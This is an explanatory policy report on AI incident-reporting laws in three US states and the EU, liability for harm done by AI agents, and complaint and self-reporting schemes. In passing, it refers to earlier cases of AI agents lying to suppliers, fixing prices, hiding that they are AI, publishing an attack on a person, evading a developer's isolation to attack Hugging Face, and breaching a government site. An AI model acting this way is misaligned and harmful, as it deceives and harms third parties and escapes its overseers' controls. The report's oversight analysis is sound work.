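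None of the three reporting rules requires a developer to tell the victim. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Incident reports are exempt from public-records laws. The states will publish only anonymized totals, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

When a developer releases a new frontier model, the laws also require it to publish a way for people to contact it. This is the closest they come to creating a complaints process, but they don't require the developer to answer.

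Illinois goes further by requiring developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids financial ties between the developer and the auditor, and payment that depends on the audit's results. The developer still chooses the auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has followed its published plan for catastrophic risks, so it has little reason to look for invented quotes.

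### The broader European definition

The EU AI Act has no minimum number of victims and no minimum loss. As DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, a "serious incident" is a failure of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
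- serious harm to property or the environment.

The European Commission's draft guidelines, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), interpret malfunction and causation broadly. Unexpected behavior can count as a malfunction, and a malfunction causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without it, even when other events come between them.

*Article 73*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident to the national authority where it happened. High-risk systems include software for hiring and for assessing credit, but not ordinary shopping or booking agents. The page says the duty starts on August 2, 2026, but an amending law of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, postponed the rules that define high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.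 Until those rules take effect, the duty seems to apply to little. After that, it could cover an agent like Luna if it interviewed job applicants in Europe, but only if its conduct led to one of the harms the law counts as a serious incident.

A separate duty covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can comply by signing a voluntary code, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. Meta, which makes Muse, declined to sign that year but must still obey the law.

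The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires developers who sign it to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, within five days of learning that their model was involved. The report names the victim or affected group, but the code's reporting rules don't require the developer to contact them.

OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by August 12. If the five-day limit had applied, the report would have been due by August 17, more than three weeks before OpenAI told anyone in Australia. But the report would have gone to the EU's AI Office, and it is unclear whether the code covers an internal test that harmed a government outside Europe.

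| Law | Who must report | To whom | Deadline | What an outsider may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Report, but officials may ignore it |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Report, but officials may ignore it |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | Report, but officials may ignore it |
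| EU, high-risk systems | The system's provider | National authority, or the AI Office for some providers | 2 to 15 days | Complain about a breach of the AI Act |
| EU, most capable models | The model's developer | AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the code | Report to the AI Office or the developer |

### The eight acts and the thresholds

The table below applies these definitions to acts from the earlier cases, assuming the model is large enough for the laws to cover it. The European column refers to the rules for the most capable models. Courts have not tested most of these interpretations.

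| Act | Reportable in the three states? | Reportable in the EU? | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying to a supplier | No | Probably not | The loss is small and purely financial |
| Fixing prices | No | Probably not | Price-fixing is not a listed act, and overcharging does not clearly harm property |
| Shopping undeclared | No | No | Nobody suffers a listed harm |
| Overloading a publisher's site | No | Probably not | A news site is not critical infrastructure |
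| Grabbing restaurant tables | No | No | Each diner and restaurant loses little |
| Calling without disclosing the AI | No | Probably not | It may break a disclosure rule without causing a listed harm |
| Publishing an attack on a person | No | Possibly | It would have to seriously damage health or breach laws protecting fundamental rights |
| Breaking into a government site | Not without death, injury or huge losses | Probably, if the breach is serious | The state laws set the bar for harm too high |

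The first six acts fall below every threshold, and all of them can benefit the customer, so these laws add almost nothing where customer review is weakest. This is partly by design. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes all three state laws as focused on the most severe harms, and a legislature that wants warning of a biological attack has no obvious reason to collect reports of less severe acts.

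The attack on Hugging Face comes closest to being reportable under the state laws, because the agents got past the isolation that OpenAI had set up. A regulator could argue that the agents deceived OpenAI to subvert its controls. OpenAI could reply that evading isolation is not deception, or that the agents' conduct did not show a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Medicare breach and the false murder tip do not come close to being reportable under these laws.

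Data-breach laws don't fill this gap, because they generally require the organization that held the data, not the intruder, to notify people. Services Australia had not noticed its breach, so it could not report it.

### Complaining without a legal duty

An outsider harmed by an agent can complain to its developer. OpenAI and Anthropic accept reports of abuse from people who are not their customers. But neither they nor any other major developer appears to publish how many complaints about agents it receives from third parties, how many it upholds or what it does about them. The publisher of Trusted Reviews says OpenAI did not answer his private messages.

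The EU's code requires little in this respect. Signatories must tell users and other third parties about direct reporting channels "if available", so a developer without a channel apparently does not have to build one. Signatories must also look for incidents in media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. A developer that never answered an outsider's email may therefore still learn of the complaint if the outsider publishes it.

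Public databases such as the AI Incident Database accept submissions from anyone but rely heavily on news coverage, so they are likely to include an agent's attack on a well-known programmer and miss an agent's bluff in a negotiation with a toner supplier.

Security researchers have a better-developed system called coordinated disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw tells the company privately and gives it time to fix the problem before going public. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed something similar for AI, with standard report forms, legal protection for good-faith researchers and a way to send each report to every developer it concerns. This would suit a supplier who can document a lie, because the same weakness may exist in several companies' models, but it is less suited to a restaurant owner who got one odd phone call and doesn't know whose agent made it.

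Regulators can also question developers directly. The UK's data regulator has a monitoring scheme for Muse, and a US Federal Trade Commission task force has demanded immediate disclosure of AI incidents. These demands don't depend on customers reporting anything, but developers can disclose only the incidents they have noticed.

In the EU, anyone who believes that a company has broken the AI Act, for example by building an agent that hides that it is an AI, can complain to the authorities. Since July 2026, the AI Office has had sole responsibility for most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. It can respond to complaints by demanding documents, inspecting offices and imposing fines. These rules give the complainant no compensation.

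### Who pays when an agent does harm

A right to recover damages would give third parties a reason to investigate and complain, but none of the three state laws provides it. Only the attorney general can enforce them, and New York's fines, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, go to the state. RAISE does leave existing legal remedies in place, so a supplier can still sue for fraud or breach of contract.

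Under agency law, a deal made by an agent binds the principal if the principal gave the agent authority to make it (actual authority) or led the other side to believe the agent had that authority (apparent authority). Employers are also liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, sometimes even for acts the employer had forbidden. Companies are usually not liable for wrongs committed by independent contractors they hire.

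An AI agent isn't a legal person, so these rules don't apply to it automatically. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A court can therefore fairly easily hold a customer to an order that its software placed, but holding the customer liable for the software's false statements is harder. Fraud normally requires a person who knew that a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true, and a customer who never read the agent's emails may fit neither description. The supplier might still get a court to undo the deal, because American contract law allows this when an important statement was false, even if the customer made it innocently.

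Courts have been reluctant to accept that software is responsible for what it does. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares, although the airline had suggested that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. That passenger had the false statement in writing and soon learned it was wrong, but a supplier may never learn that a rival's quote was invented.

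Lawmakers and scholars have proposed several ways to assign responsibility:

- **The customer pays, as an employer would.** The customer would answer for an agent's wrongs during a task, whether or not it knew of them. That gives it a reason to read the log.
- **The developer pays, as a manufacturer would.** EU countries must apply a new product liability directive by December 9, 2026 that treats software as a product. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a purely financial loss such as the supplier's $400.
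- **Nobody can blame the machine.** Since January 2026, a California law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defense that the system caused the harm autonomously.
- **Insurance covers the loss.** The law could require developers or customers to carry insurance, and insurers could then charge more for agents with a record of misconduct.

Holding customers liable also means that an honest report can cost them more money, and the appeals court's ruling in the Amazon case may already have this effect. Developers are better placed to fix the problem because a change to the model affects every customer's agent, and developers don't receive the discount. If developers were liable for patterns of misconduct and customers only had to return what they gained, both would have a reason to act, and admitting misconduct would not be ruinous.

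### Why evidence matters more than the size of the award

The right to sue is of little use to a supplier who can't prove the lie. Suppose a supplier has lost $400, suing costs $150 in time and fees, and the chance of winning is 10 percent without the agent's transcript. The expected recovery is $40, so the supplier doesn't sue. Tripling the damages, as American antitrust law does for victims of price-fixing, raises the expected recovery to $120, which is still less than the cost of suing. If a court ordered the developer to hand over the transcript and the chance of winning rose to 80 percent, the expected recovery would be $320 without any increase in damages. These figures are invented, but disclosure helps more than larger damages whenever the main obstacle is proof. The EU's new directive lets courts order defendants to disclose evidence.

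Lawsuits work badly for harm that is spread thinly across many people. A diner who loses an opportunity worth 40 cents to an agent will not sue, whatever the rules of evidence. American law on unwanted calls addresses this by setting a fixed payment per call, but a fixed payment would be hard to justify for a table that the diner might not have got anyway.

### Protecting people who report themselves

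*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses nine case studies from safety-critical industries to consider how the United States could set up incident reporting for AI. Aviation is a useful precedent because American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and regulators generally waive penalties for unintentional violations that a pilot reports promptly.

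The same protection would help a customer whose agent lied. In the earlier example of the $400 lie, immunity from $5,000 in legal claims would cut the flagging threshold from 13.55 to 1.05, which still isn't enough for most people. If the customer could also keep the discount and the developer compensated the supplier, the threshold would fall to 0.05. But customers would then profit from any lie they reported, so the scheme would need to exclude anyone who had asked for the lie or kept using an agent known to lie.

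### False complaints, too many reports and small firms

Any easy channel for complaints will attract people with something to gain. Amazon competes with the agents it complains about, and a supplier who regrets a discount might claim that an agent tricked it. Developers can limit abuse by asking for evidence they can check, such as the message and the time it arrived. They can often tell from the agent's transcript whether a rival's quote existed, but not how many diners lost a table, so they should investigate a complaint about lost tables rather than treat it as a finding.

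Over-reporting is a more serious problem. If a developer's agents ran 10 million sessions a month and lied in one out of 1,000, a rule requiring a report of each lie would produce 10,000 reports a month. At 15 minutes each, reading them would take about 16 full-time officials, who could easily miss a report of a break-in among them. Developers could instead report minor misconduct as monthly totals and serious acts individually. The EU's code already allows something like this for near misses, which are situations that could have become serious incidents but did not. Signatories may submit aggregate data on near misses, but only where a pattern appears connected to a serious incident.

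The American laws largely exempt small firms, and California's legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies that are not at the frontier. New York's fines for failing to report apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. But a small company can run an agent that burdens thousands of sites. A lighter rule could require any company that offers an agent to publish a contact address, answer complaints and keep a count of them. Even a startup could manage that, and many of those who need the address are small businesses themselves.
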